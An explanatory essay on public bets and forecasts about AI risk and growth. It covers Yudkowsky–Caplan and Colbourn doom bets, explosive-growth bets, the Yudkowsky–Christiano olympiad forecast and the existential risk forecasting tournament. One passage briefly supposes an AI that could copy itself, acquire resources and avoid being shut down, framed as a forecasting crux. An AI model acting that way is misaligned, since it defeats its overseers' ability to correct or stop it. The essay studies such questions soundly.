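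100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200,

which gives r = 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. Caplan knew this. He described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The loan raises a more serious difficulty. The end of the world would cancel Yudkowsky's debt to Caplan, but it would cancel a debt to a bank too. If he wants $100 to spend in 2017, his choices compare as follows, in 2017 dollars:

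| Source of the $100 | Repayment if the world survives | Repayment if it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank loan at 4% real interest | $167 | Nothing |
| Caplan | $200 | Nothing |
| Bank loan at 7% real interest | $241 | Nothing |

He should borrow from the bank if it will lend to him at 4%, and from Caplan if the best rate he can get elsewhere is 7%. His credence doesn't affect either choice, because the last column is the same in every row. Someone who thought AI was harmless but needed cash and had poor credit would accept Caplan's terms.

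Caplan's side of the bet is equally weak evidence of what he believed. If he had put the $100 into bonds paying 2% above inflation, he would have about $129 after inflation in 2030 if the world survived. If the world ended, the bonds would be as useless to him as Yudkowsky's promise. For money he meant to save anyway, the bet was therefore the better choice even if he privately expected the world to end, provided he trusted Yudkowsky to repay him.

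A person's credence in an early end should affect how much they borrow in total. At 90%, a borrower on these terms expects to repay $20 for every $100. Caplan later remarked that he had never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. That is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of an early end, but a much weaker one to someone at 50%, who expects to repay $100 for every $100. Such a loan is interest-free on average, but if the world survives, a person who has borrowed heavily still owes double and may be ruined.

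The objection fails in two situations. One is when the borrower has used up all cheaper credit and has no special need for cash. Suppose such a person would value $100 in 2017 and $129 in 2030 equally if they were sure to reach 2030. They would accept Caplan's terms only if 200(1 − q) were less than 129, so accepting would show that q was above about 35%. An observer would have to know a good deal about their finances to draw that conclusion.

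The objection also fails if people would still owe their other debts after the event in the bet. If Yudkowsky and Caplan had bet on an AI disaster that killed a million people, and it had happened, Yudkowsky would still have had to repay a bank loan but would have owed Caplan nothing. His willingness to pay more for the bet than for an ordinary loan would therefore have been evidence of how likely he thought the disaster was.

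### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a much larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become skeptical of work on extinction risks. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will give €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. Doubling the money in about three years and eight months amounts to real interest of about 21% a year.

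Colbourn put the probability of human extinction by the deadline at a little under 50%, while Grilo put the risk at about one in ten million per year. The terms would also have suited people with much milder views. Grilo calculated that he needed about 60% of the promised repayment to do better than investing the money at 5%. Extinction would wipe out his investments too, so he had to judge whether Colbourn would pay if he was still alive.

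Critics told Colbourn that he could borrow elsewhere for less and donate that money. He replied that banks would not lend to him because his income was irregular. He could get loans backed by his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but a fall in cryptocurrency prices could then force him to sell. He bet mainly for publicity, to show that he was serious, and he thought €10,000 would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would at the end of 2027. He also expected his riskier investments to more than double by then if the world survived. Someone who believed that would expect to profit from the deal even without fearing AI, so Colbourn's public statements are better evidence of how worried he was than his willingness to pay 21% interest.

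Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but he had trouble guaranteeing larger bets. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably could not be enforced. Leaving the repayment with a third party would defeat the purpose, because a person who must lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend than before. The optimist therefore has to trust a bettor who, if sincere, sees a good chance of never facing the consequences of breaking their word.

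Colbourn then bet against Caplan, who announced the bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same conditions and by the same date as in his bet with Yudkowsky. This time he doubles his money in under four years, a real annual return of at least 19%. Caplan thought this was a much better deal for him, but said people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI had advanced faster after 2017 than most people expected. He said only Yudkowsky and Colbourn had tried to make this bet with him.

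### Betting on growth instead

Many people who expect AI to be dangerous also expect it to transform the economy first. They can bet on very fast economic growth without anyone paying in advance, because both bettors would still be alive to pay. The official statistics that settle these bets also cover far more than a single test of an AI system, such as the mathematics olympiad.

In 2023 Barnett made two bets that world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in a single year before 2043. He staked $500 against Caplan's $2,000, and $1,000 against $4,000 from Ted Sanders, who also agreed to pay if world energy use rose that fast. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, published on Bet On It, explains that he and Barnett set the stakes in shares of an index fund because $2,000 will be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right. Caplan expected permits, politics and shortages to hold growth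 back however good AI became.

Holden Karnofsky, the former co-head of Open Philanthropy, expected something drastic but was unsure whether it would be good or bad. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These odds imply a probability of 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, that Karnofsky wins. Quadrupling output in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, while growth of 3% a year would raise it by only about 80%. Karnofsky believed his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history.

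Caplan will judge his own bet with Karnofsky. He agreed to count production that official figures might miss, such as factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes. If either man dies before the bet is settled, no money is owed, though a substitute judge will still name a winner. Karnofsky can therefore collect after a depression or a terrible war if both men survive it, but not after human extinction.

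### The August 2026 bet

On August 14, 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X about whether AI would soon make the US economy grow explosively. Within two days, he and four others had agreed on terms, which they set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. The stakes totaled $60,000 for fast growth and $240,000 against it, which implies a 20% probability of fast growth.

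MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. If output fell from 100 to 88 and recovered to 102 within a year, it would have grown by 16% but would be only 2% above its peak. "Per person" means per human, even if government statisticians someday count AI systems in the population. The bettors adjust the payments for inflation and trust each other to pay, with no money held in advance.

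The bets compare as follows, with each event stated as the side that expects drastic change predicts it:

| Bet | Event | Money | Implied by the terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | AI ends the world by 2030 | $100 now, $200 back | 5.5% real interest |
| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | Colbourn and his heirs are dead by the end of 2027 | €10,000 now, €20,000 back | About 21% real interest |
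| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | AI ends the world by 2030 | $250 now, $500 back | At least 19% real interest |
| Barnett and Caplan, 2023 | World output grows 30% in a year by 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | 20% probability |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% probability |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's, 2026 | US output per person grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% probability |

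Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll. By November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) had reported, citing a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Hanson supported Moll's. In 2008, Hanson had predicted explosive growth, but only sometime within about a century.

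In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities has begun and that standard economic theory allows explosive growth. But they argue that such growth would require three things at once: businesses would have to automate nearly the whole economy quickly, AI would have to speed up research dramatically, and people would have to keep spending their money on what machines produce rather than on scarce land or human company. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, which would still double incomes in about 15 years.

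Others had given very different figures before the bet. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth once AI automates most human work at 65%, while the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10–20%. Their question had no 2033 deadline, so their estimates can't be compared directly with the 20% in the bet. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups start from different beliefs, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did.

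### What the growth bets miss

The 20% is only approximate, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich. If fast growth doubled the bettors' incomes and halved the value of an extra dollar to them, a $40,000 win would be worth as much as $20,000 in a slow-growth world, and the break-even credence would rise from 20% to 10/(10 + 20), or 33%. Adjusting for inflation doesn't correct this. Barnett's index fund partly does, because share prices would probably rise in a boom. MacAskill's case is different because Moll will send any winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, and nobody knows how useful such a gift would be after such rapid growth.

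With a 15% threshold, MacAskill's side could also lose even if the economy changed enormously. If output per person grew by 10% a year for seven years, it would nearly double, and Moll and Ho would still win. A boom that began in 2034 would come too late. But MacAskill's side would win if growth reached 15% for a reason unrelated to AI, although it is hard to think of one.

Output per person is an average, so it doesn't show who benefits. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues modeled the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. Growth reaches 15% a year only in their extreme scenario, where workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Moll and Imas point out that output figures may also miss some of what people gain from AI.

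Above all, growth is a poor measure of danger. People who expect AI to make everyone rich would take MacAskill's side whether or not they also expect it to kill everyone afterwards. If AI killed everyone in 2031 without a boom beforehand, no quarter would have met the 15% condition, and no one would be alive to publish the official figures needed to settle the bet.

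## The Yudkowsky–Christiano prediction on the mathematics olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed about whether AI would become powerful gradually or abruptly, much as Yudkowsky and Hanson had in 2008. Bets on economic growth can take decades to settle, so in the fall of 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question that would show sooner which of them understood AI better. The best one they found was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

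### Smooth or abrupt progress

Christiano stated his view as a forecast about world economic output, which doubles about every 25 years. He expected that if AI transformed the economy, output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a few years of obvious upheaval would give researchers time to test weaker systems and governments time to react, while an abrupt takeoff would not.

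Christiano reasoned that anyone who can build a remarkable machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and that the worse one would already have been worth money. He still gave an abrupt takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky pointed to inventions that achieved little until they suddenly worked, such as the Wright brothers' airplane and the atomic bomb. He also returned to his comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so a small change could release an ability that had gone unused. AI companies, he argued, search hard for any ability that customers will pay for, so they would not overlook an easy gain for long.

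They had a similar argument about AI that improves itself. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come years before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be a month or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average and explodes if each leads to 1.001. Alexander doubted the comparison because an AI keeps the improvements it finds, whereas a reactor constantly loses neutrons.

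Both men could also cite the game of Go as support for their views. In a chat that September, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published as a transcript, Christiano estimated how far DeepMind's programs had jumped ahead of the trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind rated its best program about 3,200 points above the best one from 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano put the programs about ten years ahead of the trend, double his earlier figure. He said the jump happened because hardly anyone had been investing in Go. He expected far fewer jumps in an industry where many companies were spending billions, and he thought AI was becoming one.

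### The search for a question

The two theories implied nearly the same forecasts for the next few years. Alexander summed up Christiano's view as steady growth and Yudkowsky's as steady growth "until we suddenly die", so the two views predict the same events up to that point. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who took part in the September chat, suspected that the two men disagreed less about the technology than they seemed to. Christiano ruled out a takeoff lasting two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky considered any length in between possible.

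Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and asked Yudkowsky for a "before-end-of-days prediction". He thought Yudkowsky expected trends to break more often than they do and overestimated DeepMind's lead over other laboratories. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. He also said he would be surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky leaned towards thinking the chatbots would get there first, but he didn't think AI revenues had much to do with the danger. Neither man turned the exchange into a bet.

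Yudkowsky in turn named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky had little chance of winning before 2045 unless the world ended, so they would need a somewhat arbitrary rule for paying Yudkowsky shortly before the end.

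Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued over recent research. By their account, Yudkowsky suggested in November that EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari games, might refute Christiano's view outright. Both wanted forecasts made in advance because it is easy to explain away a result once it is known.

### Eight percent and sixteen percent

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth 7 points, and a gold medal usually takes about five full solutions. Some researchers had set up an "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that could win a gold medal.

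Yudkowsky thought that AI theorem-proving might need only one good idea, and that AI could meet the challenge within a year of the first shocking headlines. Christiano put the chance of AI meeting it at about 1% by 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. When a reader mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave it about 8% by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled their figure and gave his own as "at least 16%".

Christiano then read the papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on them. He judged that it could plausibly win gold in two of the ten years, might just do so in another four, and probably could not in the rest. Gold looked much easier than he had expected, so he raised his credence to 8%.

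Christiano (2022) set out the final forecasts that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it, while Yudkowsky gave a chance of over 16%. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

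Former contestants disagreed with these numbers in both directions. One reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, since a computer can use brute force to solve some problems that people find very hard. Another, who had won a silver medal, thought gold was much more likely, because a program that could do geometry and a few routine types of question might collect enough points in a lucky year.

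### Scoring the forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano competed for "epistemic credit" instead of money. Christiano compared their forecasts using the base-2 logarithmic score. Under this rule, a forecaster scores one bit more than a rival by assigning twice the rival's probability to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
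| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, about an eighth, to Christiano |

By Bayes' theorem, someone who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, but would trust Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if four years passed without one. Christiano first suggested that readers adjust their trust this way. One reader objected that a factor of 1.05 for Yudkowsky would be more reasonable, and Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the forecasts compared what each man had come up with in a few hours and were an imperfect test of their theories.

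Yudkowsky and Christiano had found one question of this kind, and neither could expect to gain much from it. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his expected credit was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, his was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. Either man would have needed at least 20 such independent questions to expect to gain a single bit.

Yudkowsky's forecast of "over 16%" was also too vague to score. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit if he won, and asked him to name any higher figure in advance. With a forecast of one in three, for example, Yudkowsky would have earned about 2 bits if there was a gold, and Christiano almost half a bit if there was not. Yudkowsky did not revise his forecast, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

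### Which olympiad, and by when

In July 2024 DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points on that year's olympiad problems, one short of gold. The systems had taken longer than contestants are allowed, and people had translated the problems into a formal language for them. Christiano's forecast was only about gold, so this result did not count toward it. He had thought bronze or silver much more likely than gold.

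The near miss made the exact terms matter. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required an AI built before the olympiad it attempted. In early 2025, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on the website Manifold, argued about whether it would count if a new OpenAI model got gold marks on the 2024 problems. One said it should if the model had never seen them. Another pointed out that the model would not have existed before the 2024 olympiad. A model trained later may also have read the published solutions. Christiano ruled that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

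He later added detailed rules, which appear in a copy of the market's page from the week before the contest. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to keep to the time limit and submit one answer per problem, and it would get no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He admitted that Yudkowsky might reasonably claim victory if an AI solved the 2025 problems later in the year, which would mean the two had been predicting different events. He would have given that version about a 10% chance.

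They never had to settle the point. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems under contest conditions, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the result surprised many people even inside the company. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after olympiad officials had graded its proofs. Traders on the Manifold market had put the chance at 45% a week earlier. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, which earned Yudkowsky his one bit of credit.

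Neither system solved problem 6, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem, but only narrowly. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect scores the following July.

Another market shows how much depended on the wording. The contract *ai wins math olympiad in 2025* was also about whether an AI would win gold, but it relied on the Grand Challenge or a separate AI olympiad prize to declare a winner. A trader could therefore have predicted the AI's mathematical performance correctly and still lost everything they had bet. "Yes" shares traded at a tenth of a cent, which makes sense only if traders expected neither organizer to declare a winner.

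### How much the gold medal says about takeoff

Christiano had written in 2022 that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He gave gold an 8% chance, so to be consistent, he would have had to lower the 25% only to about 23.7% if none did, because 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 ≈ 25.

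These are large changes, given that he also called the question "just a brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem-proving had attracted little investment, so even a gradualist could expect sudden gains there, as in Go. In 2022 there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the two men favored similar methods. Alexander could not tell how the olympiad related to the rest of the debate, and advised readers to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess" if an AI won.

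The olympiad result is good evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the progress was abrupt. The leading AI scores at the olympiads of 2024, 2025 and 2026 were 28, 35 and 42, a steady rise of seven points a year. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument in 2021, when he complained that people can always find a smooth graph after the event, and nobody had this graph when it would have been useful. Still, the silver-standard result gave traders a year's warning, which fits Christiano's picture of visible precursors better than it fits a sudden leap.

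The 2025 problems were also unusual in their spread of difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where an easy problem scores 5 and a "brutal" one 50. The AI systems solved the five problems rated from 5 to 25, but not problem 6, which was rated 50. DeepMind's system had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and a Google model had solved one rated 30 in the spring of 2025. The gold was therefore little evidence about whether AI could solve harder problems than before. It did show that language models could write five long proofs without a logical gap, which is impressive when no computer checks the steps.

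Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal improbable. Anyone who said 50% in 2022 would have scored 1.6 bits better than he did, a larger margin than his own over Christiano. One reader of Christiano's post said 30%, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but he was uneasy that Yudkowsky might not be the contrarian in this bet. Low probabilities were common among forecasters, including superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

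Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave two explanations for his original low estimate. He had competed in the olympiad, and thought people tend to overestimate how hard their own specialty is for a machine. He had also let Yudkowsky choose the subject. An opponent who can choose from dozens of someone's opinions will pick the one that looks most wrong, so losing such a bet is weaker evidence against the other opinions than losing a bet on a randomly chosen question.

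### Caplan, Marcus and changing one's mind

Bryan Caplan lost a bet on AI much faster, ending a long winning streak. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labor economics course, and it earned a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and it earned an A on the same midterm. In case it had picked up his answers online, Caplan gave it a new exam, and it earned another A.

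Caplan changed his mind about the technology, writing that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. But he kept betting against drastic consequences, including with Karnofsky on economic growth and with Colbourn on the end of the world. These positions are compatible, since a program can pass economics exams long before businesses reorganize around it. Caplan accepted the result of the exam bet, which was a good test of whether he underrated AI's abilities but did not test his belief that institutions slow everything down.

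In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no human-level AI by 2029. To avoid depending on a single exam, Marcus proposed five tests, and Musk would win if AI passed at least three. The tests included following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, and he ignored Marcus's offer to bet $1 million against that prediction.

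Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Under terms they published at the end of 2024, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even if the probability that AI succeeds is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. Marcus can therefore expect to come out ahead if he thinks there is more than a 9% chance that AI will fall short. Because that takes only very mild skepticism, the bet is much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's.

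Using ten tasks makes it harder to win with one narrow program, but success on several of them, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, depends on the judges' taste. Marcus had not lost a bet when the olympiad results came out, and they did not persuade him. He replied that OpenAI's model had scored only slightly better than DeepMind's specialized system had the year before, and that outsiders had seen no direct evidence that OpenAI's was more general. This was a fair point, because nobody outside the company could use the model.

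Some rationalists still followed the olympiad forecast after they had forgotten the argument behind it. When the Manifold market paid out, one reader commented under Christiano's post that they had lost track of what the original disagreement was.

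## Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 existential risk tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent decades comparing many forecasters on many questions, rather than two people on a single question as in the olympiad forecasts. In 2022 he and his colleagues applied this method to the risk of human extinction.

### From Cold War experts to superforecasters

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces Tetlock's work to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. They could not all be right, so he began to collect and score experts' forecasts.

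From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's team competed to forecast world events in tournaments held by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The team recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate of them superforecasters. According to Longterm Wiki, the team beat a simple average of the crowd by picking out such people, training them, putting them in teams and giving more weight to the better forecasts. However, most questions resolved within about two years, and Tetlock doubted that much longer forecasts would be useful.

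Effective altruists compared causes by expected value, but the probabilities for risks such as engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI came mostly from people who already worked on those risks. Superforecasters were a useful alternative source because they had public forecasting records and their careers didn't depend on the answer. Founders Pledge, an organization through which entrepreneurs give to charity, paid for one of Tetlock's papers on the subject, and the FTX Future Fund planned to have superforecasters check its judgments about AI.

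### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June through October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They could choose from 172 questions, some about 2024 and others about dates as late as 2100.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could change their forecasts throughout.

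The institute could use a scoring rule to pay for accuracy on the questions about 2024, but payment for questions about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone. For the distant questions, it asked people to predict what the other participants would say. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% but expected the typical superforecaster to say 1% would enter both numbers, and the institute could check the second as soon as the tournament ended. It also offered bonuses for written arguments that "boosted the predictive accuracy of others' forecasts", according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

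There is some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also make accurate short-range forecasts, but it is unknown whether this holds for long-range forecasts. A weakness of the method is that if a whole group is wrong about AI, the person who best predicts its mistaken forecasts earns the most.

### Estimates for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in July 2023. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes those for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

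| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for nuclear war. The experts' estimate was about 8 times the superforecasters' for extinction by AI and about 7 times for extinction by nuclear war. People who gave high odds on an AI disaster also tended to give high odds on pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about how fragile civilization is, and little about AI itself.

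The experts were also an unusual sample. The organizers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, while 19% of the superforecasters did. One reader suggested that a specialist who agrees to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is probably more open to unusual ideas than most colleagues. The 3% estimate comes from a small, self-selected group, so one can't treat it as the view of AI researchers in general.

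It is also unclear how literally to take these numbers. When the institute surveyed the public, it asked some people for percentages and others for odds of "1 in X". The answers given as odds were about a million times lower, like 1 in 20 million compared with 5%. Another reader thought the examples of very rare events shown with the odds question might have caused the difference. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of them were used to probabilities or had already made up their minds. But even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

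Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. These results may not support the lower estimates, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone whose own estimate was close to the group's median could predict that median well without special knowledge of AI.

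### Why the debate changed so few minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that beliefs converged very little over the four months of the tournament, although participants could earn money by persuading each other.

Several participants blamed the format. They debated in comment threads, in teams of about a dozen people whom they mostly knew only by username. One participant spent about 90 minutes on an early forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by the time they came. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a thread. A third thought that sorting people into superforecasters and experts had encouraged each side to hold on to its views.

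The institute arranged a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023, which should have done better if the tournament's format was the problem. For this study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people who disagreed sharply. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and talked by video. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

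Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

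Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would resolve by 2030 and that participants expected to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

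The effect is small because skeptics gave a positive finding only about a 1% chance. They said such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they could then lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if the finding never came, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%. They expected to see nothing surprising for the rest of the decade and to learn almost nothing from that. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if a single question could have settled the matter, the two groups would already have disagreed less.

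The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with the skeptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They also gave similar odds that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, by killing much of the population or making life miserable: 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical skeptic said 2450.

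The gap between the groups also depended on the event they were forecasting. For the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group. That factor of 32 is still large, but much smaller than the factor of about 170 between 0.12% and 20%. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such an event should lead to the same policies, because both were "too damn high".

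The groups' forecasts reflected different assumptions about the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way in 2008. Neither group had a track record that could show which starting point was better for this question.

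### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports accuracy on the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

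Participants also failed to beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These programs were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and perhaps slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

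Both groups expected too little of AI. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and a fourth concerned a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
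| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

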